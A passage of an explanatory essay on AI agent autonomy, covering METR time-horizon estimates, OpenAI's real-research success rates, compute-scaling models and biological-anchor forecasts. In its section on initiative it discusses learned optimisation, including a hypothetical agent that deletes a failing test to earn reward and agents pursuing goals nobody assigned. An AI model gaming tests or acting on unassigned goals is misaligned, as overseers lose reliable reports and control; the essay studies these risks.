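| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The trained model completed some tasks much more reliably but could no longer complete others within 128 attempts. This is hard to reconcile with Zhu's results, since both teams used versions of BFCL. One difference is that Zhu trained models for particular tasks, while Oh mainly compared general-purpose releases with their explicit reasoning mode switched off.

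Oh and colleagues also measure a "sharpening tax", which is how much less a trained model gains from extra attempts. It was positive in 36 of 42 cases at 128 attempts, but that alone doesn't show lost ability. A model that goes from 70% to 80% with more attempts has a positive tax compared with one that goes from 10% to 80%, even though both end up solving the same share of tasks.

The result most relevant to the original question is that the comparison changed with model size. On WebShop, the smallest Gemma 4 base model, with 4 billion parameters, still hadn't overtaken its trained version after 128 attempts, while the 31-billion-parameter model did so after about three. This suggests that larger base models contain more of the behaviour an agent needs, though nobody outside the companies knows how many examples of tool use were in their training data.

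For task autonomy, however, a rare success isn't very useful unless something can pick it out from the failures. The shop's owner could run 100 attempts at the bug and keep one that passes the tests, but couldn't send a customer 100 versions of an email and keep the best reply.

### Where would initiative come from?

The agent that fixed the delivery bug got its goal from a customer complaint that someone passed on. More practice would make it better at such jobs but wouldn't necessarily give it goals that nobody assigned.

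In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern gave an economic reason to expect AI systems to become more independent. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so a system that acts for itself is faster and more useful. It can also choose what to look up or try next, which helps it solve problems. Zhai's two-step questions illustrate this, because the agent can't write the second search until it has seen the first result. Developers have since turned chatbots into agents, much as Gwern expected.

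But the "want" in the title is a figure of speech. The pressure comes from developers and customers, who mostly want task autonomy. That pressure could lead towards initiative if they hand over increasingly broad goals. An agent told to "keep the shop running" might decide for itself to change supplier, and it would be hard to say whether anyone had assigned that goal.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described a more direct route in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). Training selects parameters by how well they perform, and on some tasks the best performers might be networks that pursue an objective of their own. Training doesn't guarantee that this objective is the one the developers intended. For example, an agent that aims to write working software and an agent that aims to pass tests would earn the same reward in training until the second discovered it could delete a failing test.

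The evidence supports parts of this argument. Andreas's examples show that a network can represent an author's purpose in a form that affects what it writes. The letter puzzles show that checking only the final answer can let invalid steps through. When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained the network to copy its own successful attempts, it learned many invalid shortcuts as well as valid ones. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer invalid shortcuts because it also penalised steps that were common in failed attempts.

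Taking an invalid shortcut doesn't show that a system has an objective of its own. To show the kind of initiative Hubinger described, researchers would need to find a system pursuing the same unassigned goal across different tasks, including when this didn't help with its assigned task. Agents in real use have sometimes taken actions nobody requested, but an unrequested step towards an assigned goal doesn't show that the agent has its own goal.

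*Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* argues that a model could also come to act on its own without reinforcement learning, because its writing ends up in the text that trains later models. If a model finds a good way to explain a formula, people may repeat the explanation in papers and blog posts, and the next round of training will strengthen whatever produced it. Over time, training could favour patterns that make the world's text more like themselves. This is possible in principle, but it would select for whatever spreads, and a pattern can spread without having goals, as a catchy tune does.

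## How autonomous are today's systems, and how much of that comes from compute?

Researchers have put far more effort into measuring task autonomy than initiative or independence. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person, which serves as the measure of its difficulty.

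### From working times to a single number

If three programmers fix the same bug in one, two and four hours, METR would rate it as a two-hour task, because it takes the geometric mean of the times, $(1\times2\times4)^{1/3}$. If a fourth programmer gives up, METR doesn't count that attempt.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers then run the agent six times on each task in a large collection, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Software marks the attempts, and staff check for successes that came from cheating. Finally they fit a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

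$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $t=h$ the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. An invented agent with $h$ = 4 hours and $\beta$ = 0.7 would do this well:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 89% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
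| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is only one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is $h\times2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$, so a flatter curve (smaller $\beta$) means a bigger gap between the tasks an agent can sometimes do and those it can usually do.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length is an average, and the model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

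The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and METR warns against the common misreading that it is how long a system can act alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do, so a 12-hour task might take an agent two or three hours. An agent could also run all week on a task it will never finish. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

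### Twelve hours, give or take fifty

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimates for GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5 below come from that update. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is the slightly lower value that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
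|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

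From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew about 3.6-fold a year. The doubling time falls to 131 days (about 7-fold a year) if we count only models released since 2023, and to 89 days (about 17-fold a year) if we count only those released since 2024. Any forecast therefore depends heavily on the starting date.

Progress has surprised even people who follow these numbers closely. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her guess now looked much too conservative.

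But the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than 12 times the bottom. David Rein of METR, whom Lee (2026) quotes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To estimate a horizon precisely, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and it was running out of tasks that the model failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

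METR now labels any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. The estimate for Mythos Preview is right at that limit, and its interval lies entirely inside the one for Opus 4.6. The difference between 12 and 16 hours therefore doesn't mean much, though the two models aren't necessarily equally good. The intervals mostly reflect how the estimates might change with a completely different set of tasks. Both models attempted largely the same tasks, so a direct comparison is more accurate than the intervals suggest.

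No time horizon for the strongest models of late 2026 is as well supported. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best available models, but he extrapolated this from Anthropic's own index of its models' capabilities.

### What the tasks leave out

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because its tasks are unrealistic. Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed several differences between the tasks and real work. Software can score every task, which rules out jobs that need much judgement. No task involves dealing with another agent, hardly any involve a scarce resource, and a single mistake has serious consequences in very few, whereas most office jobs regularly involve all of these.

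METR largely agrees. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. It also says its task times reflect how long the work takes someone new to a project, like a freelancer on the first day, and that a person who knows the code would be quicker. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean an agent can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

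Witkin also objects that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of people much like its own staff. METR replies that they are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, which addresses their competence better than the size of the sample. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much the sample matters by treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

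So Witkin's point about the sample weakens the claim that a particular model has a 12-hour horizon much more than the claim that horizons are growing exponentially. However, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

The choice of tasks affects the trend more than errors in measuring how long people take to do them. METR's older set of tasks gives a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, compared with 131 days for the new set. Switching to the new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same.

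*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) describes a more basic difficulty with reading acceleration off any such chart. Showing that progress has sped up requires a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, as each degree is an equal rise in temperature. Task length in hours may not be such a scale. If any mistake ruins a task, raising an agent's reliability per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Whether that is a tenfold improvement or one of 0.9 percentage points depends on what the user wants from the agent.

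METR has started to add less tidy tasks. Its newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the paper included much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new tests of AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

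The research group Epoch AI had a similar result when it tried six models on its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard the group expects of employees, including the two models that scored highest on its capabilities index.

### Real research work at OpenAI

Benchmarks can't establish how much of this matters in practice, and until recently there was little other evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports how often agents succeed at jobs the company's own researchers give them. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for jobs that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for jobs of four to eight hours.

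The type of work matters as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models. In a broader breakdown, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Any single number for how autonomous these systems are therefore depends on how much of the work is monitoring.

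OpenAI's data have the opposite weakness to METR's, because the jobs are real but change from month to month. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers choose to delegate. Success rates could rise with no change in the model if researchers learn which jobs suit an agent, but the figures would understate the improvement if researchers grow more confident and hand over harder jobs. The agents also didn't always succeed alone. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, which covers OpenAI's earlier report from September, says that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour jobs over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

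We can roughly estimate a time horizon from the November figures by placing each group of jobs at its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 hours for one and 5.7 hours for the other) and drawing METR's logistic curve through the two points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour jobs | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour jobs | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2 hours 15 minutes |
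| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon is far below METR's figures, but it doubled in about five months, not much slower than METR's trend since 2023. The 80% horizon barely changed. Two points are little basis for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data, so these estimates are only illustrative. Still, they help explain why people looking at the same company can disagree sharply about its progress.

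### Sixteen minutes

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam adjusts for ambiguous or impossible jobs and for faults in the tools that agents use, so its match with the 16 minutes in the table is partly luck. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. Naam adds that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

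Some of the gap comes from a difference in units. METR measures tasks by how long they would take a capable newcomer, and according to Naam, people had already estimated that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's researchers judge a job by how long it would take them, a job they call 16 minutes could take well over two hours on METR's scale. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates are about three times too long. Those estimates are also extrapolated from other test scores. The longest 80% horizon METR has measured, for Mythos Preview, is four hours, which is 15 times the OpenAI figure.

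Impossible jobs also distort the 80% level more than the 50% level. If 15% of the jobs in a batch are too vague to complete or depend on a broken server, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. Naam corrects for this, but the size of the correction is uncertain. On METR's tasks, where staff remove broken problems, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

Naam's claim that time horizons greatly overstate how much research work can be delegated to an agent without supervision is well supported, and METR gives much the same warning. The claim that real progress is slow is weaker. It holds at the 80% success level, but success on the longer jobs more than doubled in seven months. Which level matters depends on how much work it takes to check the results. A researcher who can quickly see whether an experiment ran properly will delegate at 50%, while someone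 who has to read every line of the code may find delegating not worth the effort even at 80%.

### A theory in which compute explains everything

GPT-4 needed far more training compute than GPT-3, and its successors drew on more data centres, so compute seems a natural explanation for the growth in time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this link.

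They start by assuming that a model's time horizon $Y$ depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by a factor $A$ for better algorithms:

$$Y = F(AC).$$

Then they need to know where better algorithms come from. They assume that researchers find them by running experiments, which take compute $E$, and that ideas get harder to find as $A$ rises:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-b}E^{\lambda}.$$

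Dividing both sides by $A$ gives a growth rate proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{b}$. This rate stays constant only if $A^b$ grows as fast as $E^\lambda$. In the long run, then, $g_A = (\lambda/b)\,g_E$, where $g_A$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of $A$ and $E$, so growth in the compute for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve.

Finally, let $\gamma$ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments both grow at the rate $g$ of the whole research budget, measured in compute, the horizon grows at the rate

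$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{b}\right)g.$$

As long as everything in front of $g$ is constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Halve one and the other halves.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45. If algorithms stay fixed, ten times the training compute therefore multiplies the horizon by only about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute. An earlier estimate of $\lambda/b$ for OpenAI is 0.95. With that value, ten times the whole research budget would multiply the horizon by nearly eight, because the experiments also produce better algorithms.

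For their forecast, the researchers reconstructed OpenAI's compute from 2018 to 2025 using tax filings, Epoch AI's data and some guesswork about which chips the company used. They compared it with the horizons of OpenAI's models over the same years, then applied the ratio to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model that can complete a one-month task half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delay is longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

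The calculation doesn't cover other companies, and the theory assumes much of what is in question. It assumes that only compute produces better algorithms, which rules out the possibility that smarter researchers, human or artificial, could speed up progress without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues openly acknowledge this. When they add human researchers to the equation, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, so human researchers, at least, don't change the result much.

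### Checking the link within one family of models

The theory predicts that, among models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the horizon rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For most of the 30 data points, they inferred the horizon from scores on other tests. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after they allowed for some models having been trained on too little text for their size.

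This is the most direct evidence that training compute by itself lengthens horizons, because the methods stayed nearly the same while compute varied over about four orders of magnitude. The evidence is limited, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. The trend seemed to flatten for the largest models. If the flattening is real, additional compute lengthens horizons by less and less, and the delay for a one-week task at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

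Their slope also gives an estimate of how fast algorithms improve. Any growth in horizons that the extra training compute can't explain must come from $A$, which grows by an estimated factor of about 3.5 a year, with an interval of 2 to 37. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so algorithms could have contributed from about 30% to about 70% of the growth in effective compute.

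### The speed-up of 2024

The model depends on the horizon having grown at a constant rate, and that rate looks less constant now than it did in 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability: METR's horizon, Epoch AI's own index, a combined maths score and a set of machine-learning puzzles called WeirdML. The researchers fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the later results.

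On every measure except WeirdML, two straight lines fitted best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. Epoch AI separately looked for a single change of pace in METR's horizon and found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

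If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute growth must have sped up too. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, doubling the horizon's growth rate would require compute to grow 16-fold a year, and tripling it would require 64-fold. Even the 40% speedup would require about sevenfold. Whitfill's reconstruction of OpenAI's compute shows only steady growth up to 2025. The seven-month doubling time hasn't held up well since then either. Starting from GPT-5's 3.6 hours in August 2025, it implies about eight hours by April 2026, when METR measured at least 16.

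Compute may still explain the speed-up, because the totals from Whitfill and colleagues cover training and experiments but not inference. Reasoning models use much more inference compute because they write much more. Epoch AI can't tell whether the extra inference compute caused the speed-up, because three things changed within the same few months: developers let models use more inference compute, they did much more reinforcement learning, and the models began to write out their reasoning.

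Results from 2025 suggest that more reinforcement learning isn't enough to cause a sudden leap. Ryan Greenblatt had thought that scaling it up might produce an eight-hour horizon by that summer, but reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that it didn't. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jump, even though developers had greatly increased reinforcement learning and finished several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's.

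A July 2026 experiment by METR also provides some evidence on inference compute. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six models up to \$10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, a challenge on which volunteers had already been competing for two years. METR estimated that people spend about \$2,500 worth of work for each 1% of improvement. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models achieved nothing beyond noise. The best agent was better value than a person up to a budget of about \$3,300, and worse value beyond it. This is a single task with an uncertain human baseline, but it suggests that spending more on running an agent adds some autonomy until the extra spending is no longer worthwhile, at a point that depends on the model.

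### Is it the tools?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the idea that scale is enough, thinks tools explain much of the gain. An agent that can run code and see the error message doesn't have to rely on the model alone to get everything right.

WeirdML offers Marcus some support. It gives models no external tools and only five attempts to submit working code, and it is the only measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. Another reason, Epoch AI suggests, is that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a speed-up.

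METR has evidence against this. When it moved from one harness to another in January 2026, it ran the same models on the same tasks in both. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes in the old harness and 78 in the new one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164, all well within the margins of error. Both harnesses supply tools, so this shows only that swapping one reasonable set for another makes little difference. But models from GPT-4o onwards all had tools in these tests, and their horizons still rose from minutes to hours, so access to tools can't explain that growth. Skill in using tools might explain it, and models get that skill from a mixture of text prediction and practice. If Marcus means this skill when he refers to tools, it is hard to separate from the training.

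### Why a trend line can't divide the credit

Suppose, to keep the numbers simple, that the time horizon doubles three times a year, while training compute and the quality of post-training (everything developers do after text prediction) each double twice a year. If each doubling of compute adds $a$ doublings to the horizon and each doubling of post-training adds $c$, then

$$2a + 2c = 3.$$

Compute could account for the whole trend on METR's chart, with $a=1.5$ and $c=0$. Post-training could also account for all of it, or each could account for half. All three possibilities produce the same straight line, so a hundred more models on that line wouldn't show which is correct. Adding algorithms and inference compute to the equation only makes more combinations fit.

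Nearly anything that grew steadily would pass the same test. OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year, so time horizon would track headcount equally well, but that wouldn't show that hiring people lengthens an agent's horizon. Similarly, the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher rose along with the use of agents, but eWeek points out that the company's available compute also rose substantially at the same time.

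These causes may also multiply each other's effects, in which case no fixed percentage of the result comes from each, just as no fixed percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its width. For example, reinforcement learning does little unless the base model sometimes succeeds at the task.

Researchers can learn more by changing one thing at a time, as the Llama and Qwen comparison approximately did for training compute. A fuller experiment would take base models of several sizes, train each with several amounts of reinforcement learning, and test every combination with and without tools and with different inference budgets. The leading companies could do this with models near the frontier, but it would be expensive, and none has published such an experiment. Without one, researchers have to wait for the growth rates to diverge on their own. If OpenAI's compute growth slows around 2028,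 as it projects, Whitfill's theory implies that growth in horizons will slow in proportion. If it doesn't, something other than OpenAI's training and experimental compute must be driving that growth.

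## How much compute would full autonomy take?

The best-known estimates are of the compute needed for AI with a given level of ability or impact, not for autonomy itself. The most influential one, by Ajeya Cotra, is for a "transformative" model, which *Grokking bioanchors*, from Epoch AI, explains as a model whose many copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Other estimates are for human-level AI, or for AI that can do every task in the economy. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed such forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Their definition of general AI emphasises how well a system performs tasks, not whether it pursues goals autonomously.

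These targets are a fair stand-in for full task autonomy, because a system that needed constant help would hardly transform the economy, though they have little to do with initiative or independence. Forecasts also depend heavily on which target is chosen. In a survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

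### What a brain does in a second

Cotra started from the one system known to be generally intelligent, the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, had estimated how fast a computer would need to be to match it, mainly by counting signals between neurons. The brain has about $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses (connections between neurons), and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. So between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses every second. If modelling the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the whole brain needs

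$$10^{13}\times 1 = 10^{13}\quad\text{to}\quad 10^{15}\times 100 = 10^{17}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$. Other methods gave a wider spread. For example, scaling up from the retina gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ with one model of what the retina does and $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ with another.

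Carlsmith compares the exercise to studying an old bridge to find out how many bricks a new one needs. The old bridge can show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

An H100, a chip that companies use to train AI, costs about \$30,000 and performs around $10^{15}$ operations a second. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, that is about as much arithmetic as a human brain does. But the chip can't do a person's job until someone has trained a model to run on it, and training requires running the model an enormous number of times.

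### Six guesses about training

How much arithmetic did it take to "train" the human brain? Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, gave six possible answers, or anchors. The simplest counts what one brain does from birth to the age of about 32, which is a billion seconds:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}\times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

That is only about three times GPT-3's training compute, and Cotra thought it far too low. Models learn much more slowly than people. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also be born with a head start from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. So Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, and then to about $10^{28}$ after accounting for amounts of compute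 that companies could already have afforded.

At the other extreme, the evolution anchor counts the arithmetic in every nervous system since the first neurons, about $10^{16}$ seconds ago. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system does perhaps 10,000 operations a second, and that about $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time. Together they did $10^{25}$ operations a second, so the total is

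$$10^{16}\times 10^{25} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra put the most weight on three anchors in between, which combine the brain's speed with scaling laws. They assume a model that does about $10^{16}$ operations per second of experience, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, and has around $3\times10^{14}$ parameters. Training it takes

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the operations per second of experience and $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples, which rises nearly in proportion to the number of parameters, $P$. $H$ is the horizon length, meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word that might be a second. For learning to run a company it might be years.

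| Anchor | What sets the compute | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within seconds or minutes | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $3\times10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within hours or days | $3\times10^{34}$ | 30% |
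| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback within months or years | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The last 10% is for the possibility that even $10^{41}$ isn't enough.

Horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty, and one of her examples shows why. Suppose a model needs fewer examples for skills that play out over longer times. If 80% of the examples go to the shortest skills, 80% of the rest to the next shortest, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years. Lowering the share from 80% to 20% raises the training compute by a factor of about 150,000, and in 2020 nobody had a way to measure the share.

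In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends the method as a way to set limits, which is easier to justify than using it to pinpoint a date. But the lifetime and evolution anchors are both estimates of how much compute it took to train a brain, and they differ by 17 orders of magnitude before any adjustment, so they rule out very little as limits.

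### Working backwards from human writing

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) tries to estimate the compute without relying on biology. Its method, the Direct Approach, works out how low a model's loss would have to be for an expert to be unable to tell its work from a person's. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Sempere, 2023) identifies two main assumptions. One is that if nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote a body of code, the AI can program. The other is that performance will keep improving as today's scaling laws predict.

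The starting point is a scaling law with a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

Suppose the floor, $E$, is the true unpredictability of human writing. The gap $L-E$ is then the average evidence per token, in nats, that lets an ideal judge recognise the text as human and not the model's. To be ten-to-one confident, the judge needs $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats, and so has to read about

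$$k = \frac{2.3}{L-E}$$

tokens. With a gap of 0.01, a long paragraph of 230 tokens is enough to decide. With a gap of 0.0001 it takes 23,000 tokens, the length of a long scientific paper. A human expert is a worse judge than this ideal one, so a model could pass with a larger gap. As *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* points out, a model would need infinite compute to close the gap completely, so "human-level" has to mean slightly above the floor.

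The answer depends enormously on how much text has to pass. If a developer splits compute between parameters and data in the best way, the compute needed for a given gap follows

$$C \propto (L-E)^{-(1/\alpha+1/\beta)}.$$

With the Chinchilla paper's exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, the power is about 6.5. Doubling the length of the text that must pass therefore multiplies the compute by about 90, and making the text ten times as long multiplies it by about three million.

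Barnett and Besiroglu present the result as an upper limit, because a model might learn to do a job without learning to pass for a person doing it. People have sometimes cited a figure of about $10^{35}$ FLOP as the amount needed for an AI that can write a scientific paper, but by the method's logic that is the most it should need.

The figure is uncertain even as an upper limit. A commenter on the same post objects that the fitted floor is only what a particular kind of network could reach on particular data, and need not be related to human ability. The floor would also have to be known very precisely, because a 1% error in Chinchilla's fitted value of about 1.7 nats would be 170 times the 0.0001 gap.

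Data is the other difficulty. At Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, a training run at the $10^{35}$ FLOP limit would use about $6\times10^{17}$ tokens, or two million times as much text as GPT-3 trained on. If that much useful text doesn't exist, nobody can do the run.

Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) compares rough requirements with what people might be willing to pay for. It finds that budgets of \$1 billion to \$100 billion per run could buy $10^{28}$ to $10^{34}$ FLOP over the following 20 to 50 years. A model with between $2\times10^{12}$ and $2\times10^{16}$ parameters should match anything a brain can do in a second. Dewey concluded that human-like abilities weren't clearly out of reach. But the estimated training data ranged from $10^{12}$ to $10^{26}$ examples, and the estimate assumed no significant improvement in algorithms, which turned out to matter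 a great deal.

### Where training stands now

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest known training run as of September 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that it used about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, some 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold.

It would be wrong to compare Grok 4's figure directly with Cotra's, because Cotra estimated what a transformative model would need with the methods of 2020. Effective compute allows for later improvements in algorithms. If algorithms improve by a factor $a$ each year, a run of $C$ FLOP that takes place $t$ years after 2020 is worth

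$$C_{\text{eff}} = C\,a^{t}.$$

With $a=3$ and five years of progress, Grok 4 comes to

$$5\times10^{26}\times3^5 \approx 1.2\times10^{29}\ \text{FLOP}$$

in 2020 terms. That is past the lifetime anchor's median of $10^{28}$. AI has not yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's, which counts against that anchor, though Cotra gave it only 5% to begin with.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could affect the economy, assumes that automating every task will take $10^{36.5}$ effective FLOP, with a range from $10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$. Epoch AI took both the figure and the range from Cotra's report, so *GATE* is not independent evidence for them.

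GATE also uses a different unit from Cotra's report, because it measures effective compute by the methods of 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year in the five years between the two, a requirement of $10^{36.5}$ in GATE is 243 times as large as the same number in Cotra's report. At the growth rates used below, effective compute would take about two years to grow that much.

GATE usefully models automation as gradual. By default, AI can do about a fifth of tasks at around $10^{30.5}$ FLOP and the rest over the next six orders of magnitude, with the last task automated at $10^{36.5}$ FLOP. The model therefore has no single point at which systems become autonomous.

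### How many years away is that?

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A requirement of $R$ FLOP in 2020 terms is then

$$t = \frac{\log_{10}\!\big(R/(1.2\times10^{29})\big)}{\log_{10}15}$$

years after Grok 4. That gives about 3 years for $10^{33}$, 6 for $10^{36.5}$ and 10 for $10^{41}$, or roughly 2028, 2031 and 2035. A range of eight orders of magnitude shrinks to seven years because growth is so fast.

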